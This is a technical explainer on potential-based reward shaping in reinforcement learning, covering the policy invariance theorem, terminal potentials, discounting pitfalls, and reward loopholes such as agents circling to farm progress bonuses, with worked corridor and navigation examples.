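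The alternative is a signed difference. If every state scores 1 while the pole is up and the cart is on the track, and 0 after a failure, the difference is 0 on every step until the failure, when it is −1. Without discounting, an agent that fails on step 20 and one that fails on step 499 both have a return of −1. The default reward gives them returns of 20 and 499. Until the agent completes a full episode, only the default return increases as it balances for longer.

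Adding a difference to the state-based reward can still help here. Parr suggests a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright, in radians. The agent then gets a small penalty as soon as the pole starts to tip, long before it falls, and recovers the penalty if it rights the pole. Gymnasium's limit of 12 degrees is about 0.21 radians, so the shaping rewards total at most about a fifth of a point over an episode. Each extra step of balancing earns a full point, so the potential can't make a shorter episode score higher than a longer one.

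Heating a room shows what goes wrong when the signed difference is the only reward. Suppose the ideal temperature is 20°C, the room starts at 15°C, and a controller can change the room's temperature by one degree an hour for 24 hours. At the end of each hour, the score is minus the number of degrees from the ideal.

| Controller | What it does | Sum of scores | Sum of signed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
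| Early | Reaches 20°C in hour 5 and holds it | −10 | 5 |
| Late | Stays at 15°C for 19 hours, then heats to 20°C by hour 24 | −105 | 5 |
| Early with a slip | Like Early, but lets the room fall to 19°C in the last hour | −11 | 4 |

The people in the room would rank Early first, the slip a close second and Late a distant third. The sum of scores gives that order. The signed difference gives Early and Late the same score, and puts the slip, which kept the room at the right temperature for most of the day, below Late, which left it cold for 19 hours.

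Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, encountered the same problem in a theory of animal behaviour. They measure how far an animal's internal state, such as its temperature or glucose level, is from the ideal, and define reward as the reduction in that distance. (*Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* uses the same definition to model nutrient intake.) Without discounting, any two behaviours that produce the same net change have the same value, even if one lets the body drift far enough to threaten survival.

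They answer that animals discount future rewards. They prove that when γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted total of deviations lowest. An improvement is then worth more the sooner it comes. At γ = 0.99, the signed differences in the heating example come to 4.90 for Early, 4.11 for the slip and 4.05 for Late, the order the occupants would choose.

The margin is small, though, and depends on γ. At γ = 0.999 the totals are 4.99, 4.01 and 4.90, and the slip is last again. The equivalence is exact only if the task never ends, because in a short episode the final temperature keeps most of its extra weight. If the goal is a warm room, it is better to reward warmth directly. In the corridor, the same effect of discounting would be a problem because it gives the agent a reason to linger where the score is high. Potential-based shaping multiplies the new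 state's score by γ to prevent this.

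## The policy invariance theorem and its conditions

With a discount factor, a round trip no longer cancels exactly. An agent that gains 1 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 and loses 1 for stepping back makes a small profit, because the loss comes one step later and counts for only 0.99. Potential-based shaping corrects this:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this F to a task reward R leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The result holds for any task reward, environment and bounded potential, provided γ is below 1 and the task never ends. Tasks that end need one more condition. Even if a designer gives a dead end a higher potential than the goal, the agent's best policy is still to go to the goal, though the agent may take longer to learn it.

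The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method". Ng, Harada and Russell proved it again and added a partial converse.

### The proof

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. That return consists of the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows, so

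Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation, which has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1.

The proof in Klassen's slides starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides. It then adds γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtracts it again inside the maximum. Subtracting it there doesn't affect which action is best, because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′:

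Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F. Since that equation has only one solution, Q′ must be the action values under shaping. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action is still the best.

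For example, suppose the corridor has γ = 0.99, no time limit and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. A final state must have a potential of 0, so the potential is now 0 in cell 5 and still equals the cell number everywhere else.

| Action in cell 3 | Value under the task reward | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.900 | 6.900 |
| Stay | 9.801 | 6.801 |
| Left | 9.703 | 6.703 |

Every value falls by 3, the score of cell 3. For the first shaped value, going right earns 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96, and the step into the goal then earns 10 − 4 = 6, which is discounted to 5.94 because it comes one step later. The total is 6.90.

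Shaping also lowers the expected return of any fixed policy from state s by Φ(s), even if the policy is not optimal. Policies compared from the same start state therefore keep their order and the gaps between their returns. A policy that falls 0.3 short of the best return without shaping still falls 0.3 short with it, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. If the start state is random, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the start states.

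Since no two policies swap places, potential-based shaping is never hackable relative to the task reward R.

Shaping preserves the order of policies by return only when they start from the same state. With shaping, the best return is 9.61 from cell 0 but 6 from cell 4, which is next to the goal. The lower return near the goal does no harm, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and F makes up the difference whenever the agent moves from one cell to another.

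Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the guarantee also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, like the ones in their lava grid. This holds because the shaping rewards telescope along every path, whatever information the agent used to choose it. The proof through Q-values applies to policies that observe the full state, so it doesn't show this by itself.

### Circling costs the same as waiting

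At γ = 0.99, the loop from cell 3 to cell 4 and back earns

(0.99 × 4 − 3) + 0.99 × (0.99 × 3 − 4) = 0.96 − 1.0197 = −0.0597.

Standing still in cell 3 for two steps earns

(0.99 × 3 − 3) + 0.99 × (0.99 × 3 − 3) = −0.03 − 0.0297 = −0.0597.

The agent gains nothing by circling instead of waiting. Every two-step path from cell 3 back to cell 3 adds the same discounted shaping reward, (γ² − 1) × 3, because the intermediate cell's score cancels.

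The shaping penalty doesn't make the agent hurry more than the task requires, because the discounted shaping rewards have the same total whether or not the agent takes the loop. From cell 3, walking straight to the goal earns shaping rewards of 0.96 and then −4, which sum to −3 after discounting. If the agent goes around the loop first, the loop adds −0.0597, and the remaining −3 is discounted to −2.9403 because it comes two steps later, so the total is still −3.

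With negative potentials, a loop earns a positive shaping reward. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, cell 3 has a potential of −2 and the loop earns 0.0398. This is also harmless, because the agent collects a shaping total of 2 from cell 3 however it behaves, and circling only spreads that total over more steps. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common statement that loops produce no shaping reward. The correct claim is that shaping makes no loop more worthwhile than it was in the original task.

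### The converse

The second half of the theorem is that no other shaping reward is safe everywhere. In the words of the abstract by Ng, Harada and Russell, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. (They set aside multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which obviously changes nothing.)

As with the two gates into one room, if F is not potential-based, there are two paths from the same start with different discounted totals of shaping reward. In an environment where the agent has to choose between them and the task reward slightly favours the path with the lower total, shaping reverses the choice.

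This argument depends on being able to invent an environment. Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which, so for all the designer knows, an agent could teleport across a maze. Designers usually know more. Someone building a grid world, for example, knows that the agent moves one cell at a time, even if they are unsure where the walls are.

Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing which transitions might be possible often doesn't allow any other safe form of shaping. They require F to be safe in every environment that uses only transitions from a given list. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe form if the list has what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever two different states could follow the current one, the list allows a separate action for each. In some environment, the agent can then choose between the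 two states.

A bonus that isn't potential-based doesn't necessarily change the optimal policy in a particular environment. Suppose the corridor has no time limit, γ is 0.99, and the agent receives such a bonus, worth 0.1, whenever it enters cell 3. Going from cell 3 to cell 4 and back delays a goal reward of 10 by two steps, which lowers the discounted return by about 0.197, while the extra bonus adds only 0.099. Walking straight to the goal is still optimal, as it would be for any bonus below 0.199. If the goal reward were 1, the limit would be 0.0199, and a bonus of 0.1 would make the agent pace forever.

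If the exact transition probabilities are known, the reward can also be changed in other ways without affecting the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one, called S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of every action the same. For example, suppose a jump is equally likely to land on the left or the right bank of a stream. A bonus of 1 for the left bank and a penalty of 1 for the right bank average to zero, so the agent's choices don't change. If the wind shifts and the jump lands on the left 80 percent of the time, the same bonus and penalty add 0.6 to the expected reward of jumping.

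The converse also applies only to rewards that depend on a single transition. Bahrpeyma reviews generalized reward matching, in which the shaping reward also depends on earlier shaping rewards. The agent gets a bonus, and later penalties must cancel it completely before the episode ends. Because later rewards are discounted, the penalties must add up to more than the bonus. At γ = 0.99, canceling a bonus of 1 ten steps later takes a penalty of about 1.11. The optimal policies are unchanged as long as every bonus is completely canceled and no bonus or penalty depends on what the agent does afterwards.

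### Why a final state must score zero

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero as T grows in a task that never ends, but it remains when an episode stops. It then depends on the state where the episode stopped, which the agent partly controls, so it can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a minimal example. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a terminal state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a terminal state with reward 100 and potential 10. The agent should take the second action. With shaping, the first action is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is for nearly every discount factor used in practice.

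The solution is to set Φ to 0 in every state where an episode ends. The shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent had built up. In Grześ's example, the two actions return to their original values of 0 and 100.

Imagining that the episode continues after the goal also shows why the final potential should be 0. Suppose cell 5 had a potential of 5 and the agent stayed there forever. The step from cell 4 would add 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95 to the reward, and every later step would subtract 0.05. Discounted back to the step into the goal, the later penalties add up to 4.95, which brings the total to −4. If the episode stopped at the goal, the agent would avoid these penalties and keep an undeserved 0.95. With a final potential of 0, the agent receives the full −4 on the step into the goal.

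In earlier work, Grześ had suggested giving no shaping reward for the last step, but found that this only moves the problem back by one state. If the states just before the two endings have potentials of 1,000 and 10, the agent's return still includes the potential of whichever one it passed through, because the last step no longer subtracts it.

Without discounting, giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided every policy eventually reaches one of them, because it adds the same constant to every episode's return. Klassen's bicycle example gives the goal a potential of 9, which is harmless because the goal is the only terminal state. With discounting, a shared positive potential C adds γᵀC to the return of an episode of length T. This term is larger for shorter episodes, so it rewards the agent for ending the episode early, even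 by failing.

A constant reward at every step can also be potential-based, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that adding c per step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). For 0.2 per step at γ = 0.99, the potential is −20. As an ordinary bonus, 0.2 per step made stalling worth more than reaching a goal worth 10. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the last step, from a potential of −20 to 0, gives the agent exactly 20, the discounted total of the bonuses it would have received by continuing forever, so it has no reason to delay.

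The condition also matters with several agents, where a Nash equilibrium takes the place of an optimal policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Grześ describes a two-player, two-step game with final rewards of 10, 9 and −10. The outcomes worth 10 and 9 are both equilibria. If the outcome worth −10 has a large enough potential, aiming for it becomes an equilibrium too.

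### What the zero costs

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that when every final state has zero potential and the task rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same total return, however close they came. The corridor agent, for example, gets the same return whether it runs out of time in cell 4 or cell 0. Shaping still gives it feedback on each step, but a method that compared only episodes' total returns would learn nothing from the shaping. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials in final states, giving up the guarantee of policy invariance to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

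If all potentials are negative, as with minus the distance to the goal, stepping into any final state earns a positive shaping reward, even if that state is lava. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, the straight-line potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway along, a step into lava earns 0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. But over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same shaping total of 1, so only the task reward separates them. Lava is never the optimal choice, although an agent that looks only at the next reward would choose it.

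### Time limits

Sources disagree about what potential to assign when an episode reaches its time limit. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a fixed number of steps, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only at the goal and in lava, and keep the ordinary potential when their 324-step limit cuts an episode off. Both approaches can be correct, depending on what the time limit means.

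When the deadline is part of the task, a nonzero potential at the deadline can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor agent has 100 steps to reach a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of 0.96, and failing to reach it gives 0. If cell 4 keeps its potential at the deadline, an agent that waits there until time runs out gets a shaping total of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 4 = 1.46, which is more than it would get by reaching the goal. If the potential is zero at the deadline, waiting gives 0 and walking gives 0.96, as in the original task.

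The same cell can have a potential of 4 when the agent passes through it and 0 when the episode stops there. The proof in *Reward Shaping* for a fixed number of steps allows for this by giving each time step its own potential. It works backwards from the last step, where it subtracts the remaining potential.

In other cases, the limit only exists to keep training manageable, and the task itself would have continued. Many learning algorithms then add an estimate of what the agent would have earned from that point on, a step called bootstrapping. If V(s_T) is the value of continuing without shaping, its value with shaping is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). Suppose the agent has earned a discounted task reward of G before the cut-off. Its estimated return with shaping is

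G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = G + γᵀV(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential at the cut-off should keep its ordinary value, because the last step adds it and the value estimate subtracts it, so the two cancel. If it were set to zero here, the estimate would still subtract it, and an agent cut off in cell 4 would receive a return 4 lower than it should.

A programmer therefore has to check how the learning algorithm treats a timeout before choosing the potential. The error is often small in long episodes. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, so a leftover potential could shift the return by at most 4 percent of the largest score.

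### Leaving out the discount factor

Programmers often use the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), even when the agent discounts. In his lecture, Parr says that in practice "sometimes the discount is skipped". Wang and colleagues didn't require the discount in the reward functions that language models wrote for them, which is one reason they claim no guarantee for those functions.

Rearranging the earlier split of F shows the effect of the omission:

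Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part does not change the optimal policy. The rest is a state-based reward. At γ = 0.99, it gives the agent 1 percent of the state's score at every step, even if the agent stands still.

In the corridor, cell 4 therefore gives 0.04 per step. For a goal worth 10, that is below the stalling threshold of 0.1, so the omission makes no difference. For a goal worth 3, the threshold is only 0.03, so the agent should stall. The table shows the returns from cell 4 with this smaller goal, no time limit and a potential of 0 in cell 5.

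| Policy from cell 4 | Task reward | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal at once | 3.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Wait ten steps, then enter | 2.71 | −1.29 | −0.90 |
| Wait forever | 0.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |

The correct shaping subtracts 4 from every return, which preserves their order. The plain difference reverses the order because an agent that enters the goal loses 4 points of potential and receives a reward of only 3, while an agent that waits loses nothing.

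Omitting the discount can also change which route an agent takes. Suppose a ridge and a valley both lead from a hut to a village in ten steps, and the first step onto the ridge carries a penalty of 3. The potential is 50 on the ridge and 0 everywhere else. Without shaping, the valley is better by 3. With the plain difference, the agent on the ridge gains 50 on the first step and loses 50 on the tenth, which discounting reduces to 45.68. The net gain of 4.32 exceeds the penalty, so the ridge becomes the better route. With the discount included, the agent gains slightly less on the first step and loses 0.5 for each step along the ridge, so the net gain disappears.

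The size of the potentials limits the damage. If they are never negative, the leftover reward can add at most the highest potential to a return, even if the agent collects it forever. A designer who keeps the potentials small compared with the differences in task reward can often use the plain difference without harm. Grześ notes that making it strictly safe would require tuning the reward to the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer often doesn't know.

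The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the agent. If the shaping uses g and the agent uses γ, the leftover reward is (g − γ)Φ(s′). Suppose a designer assigns the corridor potentials from −5 at the starting cell to 0 at the goal, writes shaping with g = 0.99, and later raises the agent's discount factor to 0.999 so that it plans further ahead. Standing still in cell 0 now earns 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 50 if the agent stays forever. Walking to a goal worth 10 earns about 15, including the shaping, so the agent's best policy is to stay in the starting cell.

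### When the plain difference is correct

At γ = 1, the leftover reward is zero, and the plain difference and potential-based shaping are the same. The proof then needs another assumption, because discounting no longer shrinks distant rewards. In Klassen's version, every policy must eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. The undiscounted corridor meets this requirement only because of its 100-step limit, without which the agent could stand still forever.

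Running out of time is then one way for an episode to end. In the undiscounted corridor, the goal kept its score of 5, and an agent that ran out of time kept the score of its last cell. This broke the rule that final states must have a score of zero, but it was harmless because the goal had both the highest score and the task reward. If all final scores were zero, the direct walk would total 10 instead of 15, and waiting in cell 4 would total 0 instead of 4.

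Setting the final score to zero would be a serious mistake when the difference is the whole reward. An Atari agent that earns the change in its game score has no separate task reward, and it should maximize the final score. If that score were set to zero, every episode would have the same return, the negative of the starting score, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

The two cases fit together if we split the difference into a task reward and a shaping reward. For the agent that edits persistence diagrams to lower an objective J, let the task reward be −J of the finished diagram, given once at the end. Let the potential be 0 for the finished diagram and −J for every other diagram. On every edit but the last, the shaping reward is J before the edit minus J after it. On the last edit, the shaping reward is J before the edit, and the task reward subtracts J after it. The agent therefore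 receives the difference in J at every step. Without discounting, the theorem then guarantees that this reward has the same optimal policies as the task reward alone.

With discounting, the leftover state-based reward can be just what the designer wants. In a task that never ends, the plain differences add up to −Φ(s₀) plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores. Because the starting score is fixed, the agent ranks policies as it would if it received the score itself at every step. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence, which is also why discounting favoured heating the room early.

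## Incomplete differences that make loops pay again

Rewarding changes in the score closes the loopholes only if a drop in the score is penalised as much as an equal rise is rewarded. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, quoted by Klassen, the agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal, but riding in the opposite direction was not penalised. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

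Each lap of such a circle brings the bicycle closer to the goal by the circle's diameter, here 40 to 100 metres, and then takes it the same distance away. If the reward was proportional to progress, the agent earned about 32 percent as much per metre by circling as by riding straight at the goal, whatever the circle's size, because a circle's diameter is 1/π of its circumference. An agent that circles can keep earning reward for as long as the bicycle stays up, while one that rides straight stops earning it on arrival.

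### One-sided differences

The one-sided difference has the same flaw in the corridor. An agent that walks to cell 4 and then paces between cells 3 and 4 earns 4 on the way and 1 for each of its 48 returns to cell 4. Its total is 52, compared with 4 under the signed difference. Walking straight to the goal earns 15 under both.

The goal reward would have to exceed 47 for walking directly to the goal to earn more than pacing, or 497 with a limit of 1,000 steps. Discounting doesn't solve the problem either. At γ = 0.99 and with no time limit, an agent in cell 4 can expect a return of 49.75 from pacing forever and 11 from entering the goal.

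Penalizing only part of each loss of progress reduces the reward from looping but doesn't eliminate it. If a step forward adds 1 and a step back subtracts 0.9, each round trip still adds 0.1. Over 100 steps, the pacing agent collects 8.8, which is less than it would get by finishing. Over 1,000 steps, it collects 53.8, which is more than it would get by finishing.

A designer can also create a one-sided difference by accident. Some training programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. Suppose an agent climbs three steps, each raising its score by 1, and then goes down a slide that lowers the score by 3. The signed differences add up to zero. After clipping, the reward for the slide is −1 instead of −3, so the agent receives a net reward of 2 per lap.

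Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and an episode lasted at most 10,000 steps. Each move right or down earned a bonus of 1, while moves left or up had no penalty. Agents with this bonus got worse over 100 episodes of training because they found a loop that repeatedly earned the bonus, and they gradually stopped looking for the goal.

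The sum of the agent's two coordinates would have worked as a potential here. Harutyunyan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it uses knowledge about positions, and they wanted to test advice about actions. They note that this sum works better early in training than their own method, which has to learn a potential first.

### Differences that count only in some places

A designer may want a difference to matter only near the goal. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find where a photo was taken in a simulated building they had never seen. At each step, the agent could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, which ended the episode. It had 1,000 steps and succeeded if it stopped within a metre of that spot.

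The reward came from earlier work by Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman. It gave 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal and 5 more for facing the goal when stopping, and it took away 0.01 per step. The agent also received the signed difference in its distance to the goal. Finally, to encourage it to look at the goal, it received a turning bonus:

θ − θ′ if the new position is within a metre of the goal, otherwise 0.

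Here θ and θ′ are the angles in radians between the agent's heading and the goal before and after the step. Inside the one-metre radius, the bonus is positive when the agent turns towards the goal and negative when it turns away. Turning does not affect the bonus outside that radius.

The agents learned to enter the radius, turn to face the goal, leave, turn back outside and repeat. To see what a cycle was worth, suppose that facing the goal means facing the same way as the camera that took the photo. An agent just inside the radius, facing the opposite way, can then go through these stages:

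| Stage | Steps | Turning bonus | Repaired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to face the goal | 6 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Step out of the radius | 1 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turn around outside | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Step back in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole cycle | 14 | 3.14 | 0 |

The distance rewards for stepping out and back in cancel each other, and the step penalties come to 0.14, so the agent earns 3.00 per cycle. In four cycles it earns more than the 10 for a perfect stop. It could complete 71 cycles before time ran out and collect 213.

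Yadav and colleagues repaired the bonus by giving the angle a value everywhere. They defined a new angle, θ̂, equal to θ inside the radius and to π outside it, and paid the agent

θ̂ − θ̂′

at every step. An agent that leaves the radius now loses whatever it gained by turning inside. The last column of the table shows the result. The cycle earns nothing from turning and costs 0.14 in step penalties. An agent that enters the radius already facing the right way receives the full 3.14 at once.

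The repaired formula omits the discount factor, which does little harm here because the potential, −θ̂, is never positive. At γ = 0.99, the leftover state-based reward is a penalty of at most 0.03 per step. This penalty is largest outside the radius, so it gives the agent no reason to stay there.

With the old reward, the training reward shot up after about 300 million of the 500 million training steps, while success in unfamiliar buildings fell sharply. Success kept improving with the repaired reward. The best success rates were 76.5 percent with the old reward and 82.0 percent with the repaired one. On a measure that also gives credit for short paths, the scores were 44.1 and 58.7. These figures probably understate the damage from the old reward, because Yadav and colleagues reported each agent's results from the point in training when its success rate was highest.

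A smaller network succeeded about equally often with both rewards (60.6 percent of the time with the old one and 59.9 percent with the new one), but its paths were more efficient with the new reward. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it appears only in larger experiments. A loophole may therefore go unnoticed until someone trains a more capable agent, or trains one for longer, on a reward that had seemed to work.

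The corridor shows why switching a difference on and off is risky in general. Suppose the signed difference counts only when the agent arrives in cell 3 or higher. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 1 and stepping back earns 0, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth. To limit the guidance to that end of the corridor safely, the designer can give cells 0, 1 and 2 each a score of 2 and apply the signed difference everywhere. Moving among those three cells then earns 0, and stepping back from cell 3 to cell 2 subtracts the 1 the agent gained on entering.

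### Scores that can only rise

Rewarding the signed change in a game's points, as in CoastRunners, produces no penalties, because a points total usually never goes down. The reward is equivalent to a bonus for each scoring event. If those events can recur, an agent can collect the reward repeatedly, whether the code computes it as a bonus or as a change in the total.

The other faulty rewards have the same structure. The one-sided difference is the change in the total height climbed, which doesn't fall when the agent comes back down. The gated bonus is the change in the net turning the agent has done inside the radius. Any reward is the difference between its running total after a step and its running total before it, so a reward can be a difference and still reward loops. The designer has to check that the score returns to its old value whenever the agent returns to the situation it started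 from.

If the running total affects later rewards, it is part of the state, so the agent never returns to the same state. The rewards pass the loop test only because no path forms a loop, but they violate the condition that the potential must be zero when the episode ends. For example, the corridor agent collects a bonus of 1 on each of its 49 entries into cell 3. If the number of entries is the potential, setting it to zero on the last step takes back all 49 points, and walking to the goal is again the better policy.

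In a task that never ends, the discount factor has the same effect. If n is the number of bonuses so far and γ = 0.99, a step that earns another bonus gives a reward of 0.99(n + 1) − n, or 0.99 − 0.01n. A step without a bonus gives −0.01n. After 99 bonuses, a step that earns another one gives zero, and a step that doesn't gives −0.99. The discounted sum of all these rewards approaches zero.

### Potentials that change over time

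A designer may also want to improve the potential while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs of policy invariance had assumed that a state's potential never changes. They extended the result to potentials that do, using the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in the old state and t′ is the time at which it arrives in the new one.

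The time at which a potential is calculated matters because the shaping reward has to use the same value for a cell's potential when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Suppose cell 3 always has a potential of 3, while cell 4 has a potential of 6 when the agent arrives but 4 by the time it leaves. Without discounting, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a reward of 3, so moving back should give −3. A program that uses cell 4's latest potential gives −1 instead, and the agent gains 2 from the round trip. If the potential keeps alternating between 6 and 4 in time with the agent's steps, the agent can gain 2 on every round trip. A programmer can avoid this mistake by storing the potential on arrival instead of recalculating it on departure.

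*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wiewiora showed fixed potentials to be equivalent to a change in starting value estimates, and that Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials that vary with time have no such equivalent. Time-varying potentials still leave the Nash equilibria unchanged in games with several agents.

### Turning advice into a potential

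Advice is often about actions, such as "turn the wheel left when the bicycle leans left", and can be hard to express as a score for states. Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example in which an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states. Giving that action a potential of 1 in both, which seems natural, cancels the advice if the action leads from the first state to the second, because the difference in potential is zero without discounting.

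Their solution was to let the agent learn a potential, Φ(s, a), for each action in each state. A second learning process runs alongside the main one and treats the advice as a cost. Let A(s, a) be the reward the expert would like to give. Once learning has settled, the potential satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

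The left side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right side is exactly the reward the expert asked for. In the grid version of the bicycle problem, agents trained this way learned faster than agents without advice. In a version of the pole-balancing task, they did better than agents that received the advice as an ordinary bonus.

The ordinary bonus did less damage in the pole task than on the grid, since the aim of the pole task is to keep the episode going. It still distorted the task, because the advice rewarded the agent for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning, so a pole held perfectly upright earned no bonus.

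If the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice itself, and the advice rewards going in circles, the shaping will too. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof that had seemed to rule this out.

The ordinary theorem holds because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). Here each action has its own potential, so shaping lowers some values more than others. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought the agent should add the potential's initial value, so it wouldn't need to add anything if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is correct only for the first action, and that the agent has to add the current potential after that.

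For example, an agent might get advice worth 1 for going right and 0 for going left, and always follow it. At γ = 0.99, and ignoring the end of the episode, the potential settles at −100 for going right and −99 for going left once and then following the advice. Subtracting these potentials raises the value of going right by 100 and of going left by 99, so going right keeps the advantage of 1 that the advice gave it. If the task reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, the advice can outweigh it.

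Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with a goal reward of 1 and an adviser that gave 1 for moving away from the goal. With the original method, agents never settled on the best policy, even when they explored more at the start. The discount factor was 0.3, so distant rewards hardly counted, but an advice reward on every second step was still worth 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, while an agent next to the goal could get only 1 by entering it.

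Adding the current potential let agents find the goal despite the bad advice. With good advice, however, agents using the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that when the advice is positive, the potential becomes more negative as learning proceeds, while the agent's value estimates still reflect the earlier, less negative potentials. Adding back the latest potential therefore lowers the values by more than the shaping had raised them, which discourages the actions the expert recommended.

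Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward unchanged and using a method called policy invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns the ordinary action values and a separate estimate of the value of following the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice shrinks to zero over training. The method helped with good advice in all three test tasks, and agents eventually ignored the bad advice in the two-by-two grid. But the researchers chose how fast the weight shrank to suit the advice. In the small grid, it shrank over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and 50 when it was good. Choosing the speed this way requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a designer who knew it was bad wouldn't use it.

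### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

Many agents receive a curiosity bonus for exploring, for example by reaching rarely visited states or states where their predictions are still poor. These bonuses can badly distract an agent. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, which it could never learn to predict. The bonuses also depend on what the agent has done before, sometimes over all of training, so no fixed score for states can produce them.

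Forbes and colleagues make use of the fact that any reward is a difference in a running total. Their method pays the curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, and then subtracts all of them. A bonus of F at step n of an episode with N steps (numbered from 0) adds

−F/γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ

to the last reward. The division makes up for the delay, so the discounted total of bonuses and repayment is zero whatever the agent did.

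The proof assumes that the agent's later actions can't change a bonus it has already received. The assumption holds for most curiosity bonuses but not for "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being in a state where its actions could have a large influence.

Bonuses that always sum to zero can still help the agent explore. The penalty that cancels them comes long after most of the bonuses, so the agent pursues them until it learns that they cancel out. Forbes and colleagues lengthen this delay on purpose, whereas shaping usually aims to shorten delays.

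Because of the delay, the agent may learn that the places where episodes end, such as the goal, are bad. Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so it receives small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the final penalty are close to zero on average.

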